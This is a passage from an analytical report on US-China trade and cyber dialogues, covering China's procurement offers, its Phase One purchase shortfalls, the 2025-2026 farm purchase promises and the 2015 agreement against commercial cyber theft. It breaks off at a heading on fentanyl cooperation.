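Washington was already objecting to Chinese restrictions on American beef during Paulson's dialogue of 2006 to 2008. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still has separate headings for beef, pork and poultry under "specific trade concerns". The headings alone do not show that the same restrictions lasted throughout, but two decades of talks had not resolved American complaints about the meat trade.

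### Almost two decades of procurement offers

China's attempt to join the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement has lasted longer than the Strategic and Economic Dialogue did. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to start negotiations on the agreement. USTR recorded that China agreed in the Joint Commission to submit a first offer by the end of 2007. China applied in December 2007, according to Djaghe, Jean Heilman Grier's blog on public purchasing. The table below lists the promises that followed in the two dialogues.

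| When and where China promised | What it promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, Strategic and Economic Dialogue | A report by October on how it would improve its offer | A revised offer the next year |
| May 2010, Strategic and Economic Dialogue | A revised offer by July | Submitted |
| December 2010, Joint Commission | A second revised offer in 2011 | Submitted |
| May 2012, Strategic and Economic Dialogue | An offer that answered members' requests, in 2012 | Submitted in November |
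| July 2013, Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Another revised offer by the end of the year | Submitted before the December 2014 offer |
| 2014, Strategic and Economic Dialogue | An offer broadly matching members' own coverage | Submitted in late December |

China's offers did improve. The WTO's *Agreement on Government Procurement* (2011) records that at the end of 2010 China promised to include provincial bodies in its next offer. It did so in 2011 and added municipal bodies as well, according to the WTO's *Government Procurement Agreement* (2012). The 2014 offer lowered some of the contract values above which foreign suppliers could compete. USTR welcomed that offer but still considered it far short of American demands, according to Inside Trade's *U.S. Sees Gains In New China GPA Offer* (2015).

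China, for its part, complained that members kept asking for more. In August 2010 its ambassador to the WTO, Sun Zhenyu, said that China wanted to join "as soon as possible" but hoped the members would not be "too demanding" (China Daily, 2010). He added that membership would let Chinese companies compete for government contracts in 41 other WTO members.

China could not promise to become a member, because the existing members have to accept an applicant's terms. One or two of them can hold up an accession for a long time, and Djaghe reports that this has happened to Costa Rica and Albania. So in the dialogues, the United States could only ask China for offers.

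The timing of China's offers is a rough test of whether the dialogues made a difference. China submitted five revised offers between July 2010 and December 2014, when the two forums were setting deadlines for them, and one in the 11 years after that. This suggests the annual meetings sped up the submissions. But both forums kept meeting in 2015 and 2016 without getting a new offer, so their end can't fully explain the slowdown.

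The one later offer, in October 2019, was also substantial. According to Djaghe, it covered all of China's provinces, added 16 state-owned enterprises and military bodies, and opened all construction services. It came three years after the Joint Commission's last meeting and during a tariff war, so China evidently did not need a standing dialogue to make a better offer.

As of December 2025, China had not replaced the 2019 offer, but it had given up one demand that had blocked a deal, for transitional measures that the agreement reserves for developing countries. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer seek new special treatment in WTO negotiations, and it indicated that its next procurement offer would reflect this, according to Djaghe.

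China's procurement rules still favour domestic goods. The draft procurement law that the legislature published in June 2026 would keep the requirement to buy domestic goods and services, with exceptions such as when they are not available on reasonable terms. A government policy issued in September 2025 also gives domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when buyers compare bids (Djaghe, 2026), so a domestic bid of 110 yuan can beat a foreign bid of 100.

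This affects China's 2010 Joint Commission promise that government buyers would treat innovative products made in China by foreign-owned companies the same as those made by Chinese-owned ones. Whether foreign-owned factories benefit from the price advantage will now depend on what counts as "made in China". The government plans to set the detailed criteria product by product over five years.

The United States, already a member of the agreement, also has domestic preferences. Other members have raised concerns about the Build America, Buy America Act, which requires a large share of domestic content in infrastructure projects. The US government replied that it would apply the act in line with its obligations.

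### The Trade Representative's verdict and the companies' view

USTR, which co-chaired the Joint Commission, concluded in a January 2018 report to Congress, quoted by ITIF, that the high-level dialogues had largely been unsuccessful because "Chinese policymakers were not interested in moving toward a true market economy". The report explicitly said that American policymakers were not to blame.

This view outlasted the first Trump administration. Katherine Tai, President Biden's Trade Representative, said on the release of the 2024 compliance report that China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach" (USTR, 2025). In another annual report, USTR preferred talks on the most fundamental problems to "resuming dialogues focused on isolated issues", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

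USTR went further in its *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026), writing that by 2016 the combination of dialogues and WTO lawsuits "had failed". This time it partly blamed earlier US presidents and senior officials, who it said had mostly lacked the political will to back up enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 report. If weak enforcement was part of the problem, we can learn less from the record about what a dialogue backed by firmer pressure could achieve.

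USTR was also using a much tougher standard than a count of kept promises, because China could have kept nearly all of its commitments on recalls, software and procurement offers without becoming a market economy. The 2010 promises on state-owned enterprises came closest to that aim, and they were among those whose results USTR had not reported when GAO looked. USTR was also defending a change of policy on both occasions, first towards tariffs and then towards what it calls managed trade.

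American companies in China tend to focus more narrowly on whether a particular rule has improved. In July 2026 the US-China Business Council, which has more than 260 member companies, submitted comments on the draft procurement law. USCBC (2026) called the draft "an important step toward optimizing the business environment for government procurement", even though the draft keeps the preference for domestic goods. The council was petitioning Chinese lawmakers, so some of the praise may be courtesy. Still, it is consistent with the device makers' evidence on recall rules. Companies can benefit from a clearer regulation even when the wider system doesn't change.

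Since 2023 China's commerce ministry has published an annual report on American compliance with WTO rules, so each government now publishes a yearly account of the other's failings. When it released the 2025 edition, the ministry described the reports as a response to "trade bullying" and double standards in industrial policy, among other things (MOFCOM 2025).

The current Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has set a lower goal for trade talks with China. Li (2026), in *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices*, reports that when an interviewer asked in May 2026 whether the administration was giving up on persuading China to reform its system, Greer replied, "I would say, mostly." He hoped instead for managed trade and perhaps "some reform around the edges". ITIF opposes the new Board of Trade that is meant to manage this trade, and expects China to use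 it to stall, as it believes China did in the Joint Commission. But the Joint Commission's better results could fairly be called reform around the edges, so talks with China have produced what Greer is asking for before.

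## Trade figures against fixed targets: the 2020 Phase One agreement

The managed trade that Greer now hopes for has already had one full trial. In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy specific dollar amounts of American goods and services within two years. Anyone could check the result against official trade figures, which was not true of most promises from the earlier dialogues. Phase One is therefore probably the clearest test of compliance in four decades of trade talks.

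The agreement halted a tariff war that began in 2018, when the first Trump administration started imposing tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair foreign practices and retaliate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), those tariffs covered about $370 billion of imports from China, and China retaliated against $110 billion of US trade. President Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed the deal on 15 January 2020 as the first of several planned agreements.

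### How the target worked

The central clause, as quoted by the law firm Nixon Peabody (2020), required Chinese purchases over two years to "exceed the corresponding 2017 baseline amount by no less than $200 billion". The increase consisted of $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm goods.

China bought about $151 billion of the covered goods and services in 2017. Two years at that level come to $302.4 billion, and the extra $200 billion brings the full target to $502.4 billion. The agreement set targets of $227.9 billion for 2020 and $274.5 billion for 2021, so more than 60 percent of the increase fell in the second year.

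The 2017 base year made the targets harder to meet. The tariff war had pushed sales below their 2017 level by 2019, so exporters had to win back lost customers before any purchase counted as extra. The agreement also left out 27 percent of the goods the United States had sold to China in 2017, so buying those did not count toward China's targets.

Chad Bown's *US-China phase one tracker* (2021), from the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, compared monthly purchases with the annual targets. It used both Chinese customs data and US export data, so readers did not have to rely on either government's figures alone.

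### What China bought

In February 2022, Bown published a final tally, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022), which put China's purchases at $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of what it had promised. That was $13.6 billion less than two years of purchases at the 2017 level, so China had bought none of the extra $200 billion.

This finding covers the total, but results differed widely across the four categories. In the table below, the Congressional Research Service is the source for the extra amounts, and Bown is the source for the shares bought. The 2017 levels and the last column are approximate calculations from those figures.

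| Category | Two years at the 2017 level | Extra promised | Share of full target bought | Purchases against the 2017 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $133 billion | $77.7 billion | 59% | About $9 billion below |
| Services | $112 billion | $37.9 billion | 52% | About $34 billion below |
| Farm goods | $42 billion | $32 billion | 83% | About $19 billion above |
| Energy | $15 billion | $52.4 billion | 37% | About $10 billion above |

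China bought more American farm goods and energy than in 2017, but its combined purchases of services and manufactured goods fell by a larger amount. Energy scores lowest in the table even though purchases grew, because its target was more than four times the 2017 level. The percentage of a target that China met therefore depends on how high the negotiators set the target as well as on how much China bought.

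USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives a different total. It puts the promise at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, without explaining how these figures were calculated. On either set of figures, China missed the target by roughly two-fifths.

### Why China fell short

The pandemic is a good explanation for the shortfall in services, but not for the whole shortfall. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and both tourism and business travel fell by 90 percent in 2020. Fewer Chinese students also came to American universities. Even if China had met its services target in full, its total purchases would have reached only about 72 percent of what it had promised.

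The pandemic explains much less of the shortfall in goods. China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose 31 percent in 2021, so Chinese buyers were still spending, but not enough on the American products in the agreement. Part of the problem may have been on the American side, since US exports to all countries fell 16 percent in 2020. A shortage of shipping containers may also have held back exports. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese exporters rushed empty containers home before American exporters could refill them, though Bown says nobody knows how much this reduced exports.

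Sales of US aircraft, engines and parts to China reached 18 percent of their target. They had already fallen sharply in 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed and regulators grounded the model. China cancelled orders in April 2020. The agreement gave credit for orders as well as deliveries, so China could have earned some by ordering planes for later years, but nobody had announced any new orders by the end of 2021. Beijing may have been responsible for the lack of new orders. The Biden administration complained that Chinese policy was holding back sales, and Chinese regulators did not tell airlines until December 2021 to make the changes that would let the MAX fly again.

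Car exports reached only 39 percent of their target, mainly because of the tariff war. When China put retaliatory tariffs on American vehicles in 2018, companies such as Tesla and BMW moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States. China lifted those tariffs in early 2019, but the exports did not recover.

Some of the targets look impossible to meet in any year. According to a Bloomberg report that Bown cites, the US energy industry told the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to supply what China had promised to buy. In an interview with Semafor before the May 2026 summit, Bown called the commitments "completely unrealistic". China was behind from the start and never caught up. Its purchases had reached only 54 percent of the prorated target by the end of June 2020, so the shortfall is hard to blame on the change of US president in January 2021.

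Weak Chinese commitment to the targets is harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the shortfall to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. China also kept many of its retaliatory tariffs, which discouraged private firms from buying American goods and may have left more of the purchasing to state-owned enterprises. The law firm Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) pointed out that the agreement did not commit China to cut its tariffs, although everyone understood that China would have to cut them or grant exemptions to reach the targets.

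Even a determined Chinese government could not have met the energy target or revived travel to the United States in 2020. But Chinese imports boomed in 2021, and rising prices made targets set in dollars easier to meet. By October 2021, China's import prices were 22 percent above their December 2019 level. Weak purchases of American manufactured goods that year suggest that Beijing was not trying very hard, at least outside agriculture.

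### What the purchases would have been anyway

Farm goods came closest to their target, but much of the growth had causes other than the agreement. African swine fever had killed many of China's pigs, and in 2020 and 2021 China imported about five times as much pork from the rest of the world as in 2017. Its corn and wheat purchases grew after it began to comply with a 2019 World Trade Organization ruling, which also helped other exporters. Sales of soybeans, which made up about 60 percent of American farm sales to China in 2017, recovered from the tariff war but ended more than 30 percent short of their target.

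Bown also estimated what the United States would have sold to China with no tariff war and no agreement. He assumed that US goods exports would have kept pace with China's imports of the same products from the world, and US services exports to China with US services exports generally. Actual exports from 2018 to 2021 were about 19 percent below this estimate, with losses growing from $24 billion in 2018 to $39 billion in 2021. The exact figure is uncertain because the method may count some of Boeing's losses as effects of the tariff war. Still, it is hard to see a net gain from the purchase promise when exports had not quite regained their old level.

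American products outside the agreement did even worse than those inside it, which is weak evidence that the promise changed what China bought. But the decline in uncovered products offset any gains in covered ones, so Chinese buyers seem to have shifted some purchases to goods that counted towards the targets without buying more overall.

### The better record on rules

China did more to carry out the promised changes to its rules. The agreement defined electronic intrusion as a way of stealing trade secrets. It also shifted the burden of proof to the accused company in some cases, for example when it had access to the secret and used materially the same information. In finance, China reduced some limits on foreign ownership and licensed a few American firms. In agriculture, it removed some barriers that had no scientific basis, which Bown credits with helping some exports.

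In its report to Congress covering 2021, USTR (2022) acknowledged that China had followed through on some provisions but said it had not carried out some of the more significant ones, including those on agricultural biotechnology. China had also not completed a promised risk assessment of ractopamine, a feed additive that American farmers use to produce leaner pigs and cattle.

According to the same USTR report, many of the Phase One commitments reflected changes that China "had already been planning or pursuing for its own benefit", particularly on intellectual property and financial services. Critics had raised the same problem with the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. If USTR is right, China complied better on rules partly because it had promised changes it already wanted. The commercial results were also slow to appear. American earnings from financial services and from charges for intellectual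 property in China both declined slightly in 2020.

Some of the agreement's terms required very little of China. It promised to review applications from Mastercard, Visa and American Express but did not promise to approve them. According to the Congressional Research Service, China still required foreign card companies to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, in a market controlled by a state monopoly.

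In an October 2025 notice, USTR described the record more harshly, writing that China appears not to have lived up to its commitments on intellectual property, forced technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. USTR wrote the notice to open a case against China and gave no examples, so the 2022 report is probably the better guide to what China had done by then.

### American conduct and China's complaints

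The United States made no matching promise to buy Chinese goods, so it has no purchase record to compare with China's. Its main concession was to cut tariffs on one group of goods from 15 to 7.5 percent, though Covington notes that this cut was not in the agreement's text. It took effect on 14 February 2020, as announced. The United States kept its 25 percent tariffs on about $250 billion of other Chinese goods, and in 2024 the Biden administration raised tariffs on some products, including electric vehicles, semiconductors and steel.

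China denies that it broke the agreement. In February 2026, its commerce ministry told Washington to "not shift blame" or "create trouble" (Wang, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*, 2026). In March, the ministry opened two investigations into American measures that it believes disrupt global supply chains and impede trade in green products. It said that some of these measures may violate WTO rules or agreements between the two countries. In September, it extended both investigations to 27 December because of their complexity (People's Daily Online, *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27*, 2026).

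Bown thought both sides showed some bad faith by signing targets that were unrealistic from the start. His criticism seems fair. American tariffs on industrial inputs raised costs for the manufacturers whose exports were supposed to grow, so Washington was making its own target harder to reach.

### A dispute procedure with no judge

The US government said in *China Phase One Agreement* (2020) that the agreement contained "a strong dispute resolution system" that would ensure prompt enforcement. The system gave the two governments 90 days to settle a complaint. If they failed, either could take proportionate action, which the agreement did not specify. The agreement also set up a Trade Framework Group, led by the Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, to meet every six months on unresolved questions about intellectual property and agriculture.

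When China missed the targets, the United States did not carry this procedure through to retaliation. USTR's 2025 notice refers to five years of "engagement" with China over the problems but mentions no penalty under the agreement. One likely reason is that a penalty would have added little, because Washington already had tariffs on most Chinese imports and could raise them under its own law. Retaliation might also have led China to abandon the rule changes, which American companies wanted to keep. And because the system had no neutral judge, one of the two parties would have had to rule on whether the pandemic excused the shortfall.

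The second Trump administration turned to American law instead. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Trump ordered a review of China's compliance on his first day back in office. USTR opened a formal Section 301 investigation on 24 October 2025 and held a public hearing on 16 December. The two governments agreed a trade truce less than a week after the investigation opened, but Greer said the investigation would continue. Transport Topics' *US Pushes Ahead With China Trade Probe Despite Truce* noted that the investigation could give Trump leverage in later talks.

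The investigation had still produced no finding when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on 21 May 2026, almost four and a half years after the purchase deadline, even though anyone could calculate the shortfall from public data. In November 2026 USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies, including China, but those cases concern excess manufacturing capacity, not Phase One.

### The purchase promises of 2025 and 2026

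The two governments have returned to purchase targets since the truce. According to the White House, China agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year through 2028. In May 2026 the White House announced that China had also promised to buy $17 billion a year of other farm goods through 2028. At the September summit it announced a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million tonnes of coal in 2027 and 2028, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Nobody can check the coal promise until deliveries are due.

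The soybean target is much more modest than those of Phase One. American soybean exports to China fell 33 percent to 14.5 million tonnes in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to the farm-trade writer Keith Good (2026, *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying*). This implies exports of about 21.6 million tonnes the year before, so the annual target is only about 15 percent above a recent year's trade. The parties also set the target in tonnes, which removes the effect of price changes.

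China seems likely to meet its 2026 target of 25 million tonnes of soybeans. It had bought nearly half by early September, according to China Economic Review's *China buys 1MN tons of soy ahead of US summit* (2026). By mid-November it was close to the full amount, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Good (2026), *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*. Stocks in Brazil, a leading rival exporter, were falling, so Chinese importers may have needed some of these beans even without the target.

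Whether China has met the target will depend partly on how purchases are counted. US Agriculture Department data in Good (2026), *China Drives 80% Jump in U.S. Soybean Export Commitments*, show 17.2 million tonnes of export commitments to China by 12 November. But that figure is for the new crop season, whereas the target covers the calendar year, and it includes beans sold but not yet shipped. A sale in December with delivery in February could count towards either year, unless the governments have agreed on a rule.

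China looks less likely to keep the $17 billion promise. From January to September 2026, it bought $7.2 billion of American farm goods other than soybeans, according to a Reuters analysis reported in KXEL's *Chinese buying of U.S. farm goods remains weak* (2026). That put it on course for the lowest annual total in seven years. In May, China renewed permits for hundreds of American beef plants, a checkable government act, but beef shipments barely recovered because American prices were high and Chinese demand was weak.

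The two governments also describe the promise differently. Beijing never formally confirmed the $17 billion. Its commerce ministry has spoken only of a "guiding target" for expanding farm trade in both directions, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国采购美国农产品进度缓慢* (2026). In November, ministry spokesperson Huang Ling made larger farm purchases conditional on reciprocal tariff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *China Ties Expanded U.S. Farm Buying to Reciprocal Tariff Cuts* (2026). The two sides had agreed in September to cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, but the cuts on farm goods were still pending in mid-November. The US Treasury said on 6 November that Bessent and Greer had pressed Vice Premier He Lifeng for "full and immediate implementation" of the 2025 truce (Newsroom America).

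Even if both governments accepted the figure, nobody outside them could say how much China has to buy for 2026. The White House has said that the first year is prorated, but not from what date. *China's US Soybean Buying Masks Broader Farm Trade Weakness* (Good, 2026) quotes Reuters on two possible starting points: after the May announcement, or when China's tariff cuts are final. China would have to buy about $10.6 billion by the end of December if the year is counted from mid-May, but might have to buy almost nothing this year if it is counted from the tariff cuts.

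The new Board of Trade, which began work in September, could settle the start date and the list of products that count. Bown told Semafor that such a board might improve communication and help ensure that promised purchases happen. The board has little time to show that it can do this before the current truce expires on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, 2026).

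## Intrusions before and after the talks: the cyber working group and the 2015 agreement

In September 2015 the American and Chinese governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Hacking leaves no public record comparable to the customs data that largely settled whether China met its Phase One targets. The best public evidence on what happened after the agreement comes from private security firms, which see only the intrusions that they or their customers discover.

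Regular talks on hacking began in 2013, after a run of public accusations against the Chinese military. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, lists several, including a New York Times report of a break-in to its own network and a Pentagon report to Congress. Secretary of State John Kerry announced a cyber working group on 13 April, during a visit to China, according to the Arms Control Association (2013). The group first met on 8 July. Christopher Painter, the US coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the two sides, according to the BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets*.

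At China's request, the Americans agreed to discuss economic theft separately from military operations and espionage. The Council on Foreign Relations called early reviews of the meeting "fairly positive", and the two sides agreed to meet again by the end of the year. But Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had just disclosed the scale of American surveillance, which made it harder for Washington to complain about China's.

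China suspended the group ten months after that first meeting, on 19 May 2014, the same day the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers. It was the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain. According to DW's *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges* (2014), the officers had allegedly stolen secrets from nuclear power, metals and solar companies to benefit Chinese state-owned firms. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced the suspension in *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), blaming an American "lack of sincerity" about solving the problem through dialogue. The spokesperson also said that China's government and military had never stolen trade secrets by hacking, and that the United States spied on Chinese ministries, companies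 and universities.

### The threat of sanctions

With the working group suspended, the Obama administration increased the pressure. In April 2015 the president signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. In late August, the press reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, days before Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

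On 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement. Only three months earlier, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue had produced no specific Chinese commitment on cyber theft, so the threat of sanctions probably helps to explain why China agreed when it did. That autumn the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith considered two other possible explanations: that the deal had little substance and China would carry on as before, or that Washington had made secret concessions. *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (Goldsmith 2016) later added a third, based on Chinese domestic politics, which is discussed below.

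### What the promise covered

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual ..." including trade secrets and private business data, to give companies or industries a competitive edge.

A theft broke the promise only if it met three conditions. A government had to carry it out or knowingly support it, so theft by a criminal gang without official knowledge did not count. The thieves had to take business information by hacking, so bribing an employee to copy files did not count. They also had to intend to help companies compete.

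The last condition left out most espionage. Both governments remained free to hack each other's ministries, read officials' email and steal weapons designs for their own armed forces. The promise also did not cover breaking into power or water companies to prepare for wartime sabotage.

Suppose that hackers working for a Chinese ministry copy the design of a navigation system from an American aircraft company. China has kept its promise if its air force uses the design in missiles, but has broken it if the ministry passes the design to a Chinese manufacturer to help it win export orders. The American company sees the same break-in either way. FireEye uses navigation technology as its own example, and says such thefts are hard to classify without knowing how the thief will use the data.

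The agreement had no inspections or penalties, and neither government had to show that it had stopped stealing. It set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, but the dialogue's main task was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help.

### The cybercrime dialogue

The dialogue met three times under Obama, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. State Councilor Guo Shengkun led the Chinese side, and the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security were supposed to lead the American side. Both missed the June round in Beijing because of the investigation into a mass shooting in Orlando, according to The Diplomat (2016), so an under secretary took their place.

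Readers can follow particular promises from one meeting to the next in the Justice Department's official summaries of the three rounds: *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) and *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

| Promise | What followed by December 2016 | Level of result |
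|---|---|---|
| Meet by the end of 2015, then twice a year | Kept in 2015 and 2016; the two sides then recommended meeting yearly | Contact |
| Guidelines for requesting help and answering requests | Agreed at the first round | Government act |
| A practice exercise in spring 2016 | Held in April | Contact |
| A second exercise before the third round | Not mentioned in the third summary | Unclear |
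| A hotline for problems with requests | Procedures agreed in June 2016, launch announced in December | Contact |
| A seminar on network protection in August 2016 | Held in China | Contact |
| Cooperation on criminal cases | A joint status report on cases, with no totals in the summaries | Unclear |

This is a fairly good record of follow-through, especially for a dialogue only a year old. The hotline was slow to set up, though. The presidents agreed to it in September 2015, and officials announced its launch more than 14 months later. The third summary says that the two sides would "continue to use the hotline" but gives no example of a call.

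Guo said that the dialogue had brought "tangible results", according to CRI English's *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). The Americans were more guarded. The day after the third round, National Security Advisor Susan Rice met Guo to stress the importance of "fully adhering" to the 2015 commitments, according to The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). She evidently did not regard the matter as closed, though this doesn't establish that she thought China was breaking the commitments. The two sides planned a fourth round for 2017, but that year the new US administration set up a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity instead.

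### FireEye's count

In June 2016 FireEye published the best-known attempt to measure what had changed. The company examined records going back to early 2013 on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 "network compromises", or cases where a group entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

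The researchers counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Goldsmith reads the study's graph as showing 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 from autumn 2015. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Intrusions fell further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspected that China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity during the visit.

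The monthly graph almost certainly counts every intrusion still under way, not just new ones, because five months with 60 new break-ins each would already exceed the study's total of 262. An intruder who stays in a network for half a year would then be counted six times, so the monthly count can fall either because hackers break in less often or because victims find and remove them sooner.

The most recent figures are also the least reliable. Some of the intruders in the study had been active in a network for months, and FireEye finished counting only weeks after the last month on its graph, so it had probably not yet discovered some of the break-ins of spring 2016. This affects the 2014 figures much less, so the early part of the decline is more reliable than the low point at the end.

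FireEye's data were also incomplete. MIT Technology Review describes the study as charting attacks on the firm's clients, and FireEye acknowledges that its view of each region depends on its customer base. But FireEye sells protection against hackers and so has little commercial reason to announce that a major threat has shrunk, which makes its finding of a decline more credible.

One comparison from the study overstates the change. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that the firm had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, whereas only 13 penetrated company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The 13 exclude groups that attacked only other targets, such as organisations in Russia and Southeast Asia.

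FireEye's count is hard to use for judging compliance, mainly because it includes intrusions of every kind, even those against government bodies, while the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. FireEye lists ten examples of activity against companies after the agreement or shortly before it. The targets included chipmakers, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. In some cases the hackers gathered files, apparently to take them out, but FireEye does not report seeing business secrets leave any of these networks. Some of the files concerned US military projects, which the promise did not protect. The examples show that Chinese groups were still breaking into American companies, but they can't establish whether China broke its promise.

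Other experts drew a stronger conclusion than FireEye's data supported. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise, in a story Fortune ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). Gadgets 360's version (2016) adds a warning from Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security firm Kaspersky, who had seen a flurry of new espionage against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group seemed to have stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to Russian government targets. Baumgartner gave no count to compare with FireEye's. But FireEye's total did not cover Russia, so if hackers moved from American to Russian targets, FireEye would have recorded a fall even if they were as busy as before.

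### Why the intrusions fell

The decline in intrusions began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The sanctions threat also came too late to start it, although it may explain the extra drop before Xi's visit.

The indictments fit the timing much better, because the decline began around when the Justice Department announced them. They might have worked by making China fear further exposure or punishment. But if American pressure was the main cause, we would expect the fall to be concentrated in the United States. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and the 25 other countries, without monthly figures for each, so we can't check this from the published data.

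Xi's reorganisation of the military and the government fits the timing about as well. He took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014 and set up a military research centre on cyberspace that June. He was also punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and these could have included army hackers who stole secrets for companies on the side. The largest military change, a new force that combined cyber operations, came only at the end of 2015. If reorganisation was the main cause, army hackers should have cut back more than civilian ones, but FireEye did not publish separate figures for the two groups.

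Goldsmith, who had been sceptical of the agreement, suggests that the indictments and the reorganisation worked together. In his account, Xi learned from the American accusations what some of his officials were doing without permission, which helped him control them. John Carlin, the US official who oversaw the indictments, had similarly said that not everyone in the Chinese government may have known what the hackers were doing. If so, the accusations worked mainly by giving Xi information he could use. This is plausible, but it depends on what Xi knew and when, for which there is no public evidence.

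Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye called the remaining threat "less voluminous but more focused", and described one group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. But it found no coordinated change of methods across the groups, which suggests that better concealment does not explain the whole decline. It probably explains some of it, because no firm can count the intrusions it misses.

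The decline is hard to credit to standing talks because most of it took place while the working group was suspended and before the cybercrime dialogue existed. China may also have found the 2015 promise easy to make because Xi was already reducing this kind of theft for his own reasons. Critics of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue suspected the same of many of China's other promises.

The agreement could still have helped to keep Chinese hacking of companies low, because without it the hacking might have risen again after Xi's visit. The fact that hacking was already falling before the agreement doesn't rule this out. To test it, researchers would need several more years of data that separate commercial theft from other espionage, but FireEye's study ended eight months after the agreement.

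### Accusations since 2016 and the talks in 2026

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and senior US officials said that this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied it. The officials relied on the indictment, whose allegations no court has tested. If they were right, China broke the commitment within about three years.

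The largest recent disputes are mostly about spying and sabotage, which the 2015 promise did not cover. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes a Chinese breach of American telecommunications companies, discovered in 2024, that may have taken information from nearly every American. It also criticizes US presidents for being inconsistent about raising such attacks with Xi.

Trump said that he raised hacking with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and that Xi responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "We spy like hell on them too," Trump told reporters, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, lists cyber competition among the important issues that received only "a light touch" at the summit.

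In August the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which it said Chinese state-backed hackers had used against critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks. Two days later the department narrowed its claims, according to Stanciuc (2026). It had first listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the hackers' victims, but now called them targets and said that the hackers had breached only some of them.

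China's foreign ministry said the American statement lacked evidence, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time and preparing to disrupt it, and complained that Washington had never responded. If both governments' accusations are true, each has broken into the other's infrastructure without violating the 2015 promise.

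Before Xi's September visit to Washington, the United States planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Nikkei report cited in Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026). The official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel but no separate item on hacking.

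Both governments still say the other should change first. Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, has criticised Washington for making demands it does not meet itself, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. On 9 October, after further American accusations, Xinhua reported that a ministry spokesperson had urged the United States to give up "double standards" and deal with cybersecurity through "equal-footed dialogue and consultation" (*China urges U.S. to build relationship characterized by peace, stability, mutual respect*, 2026).

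## Drug laws, seizures and deaths: fentanyl cooperation, 2018–2026

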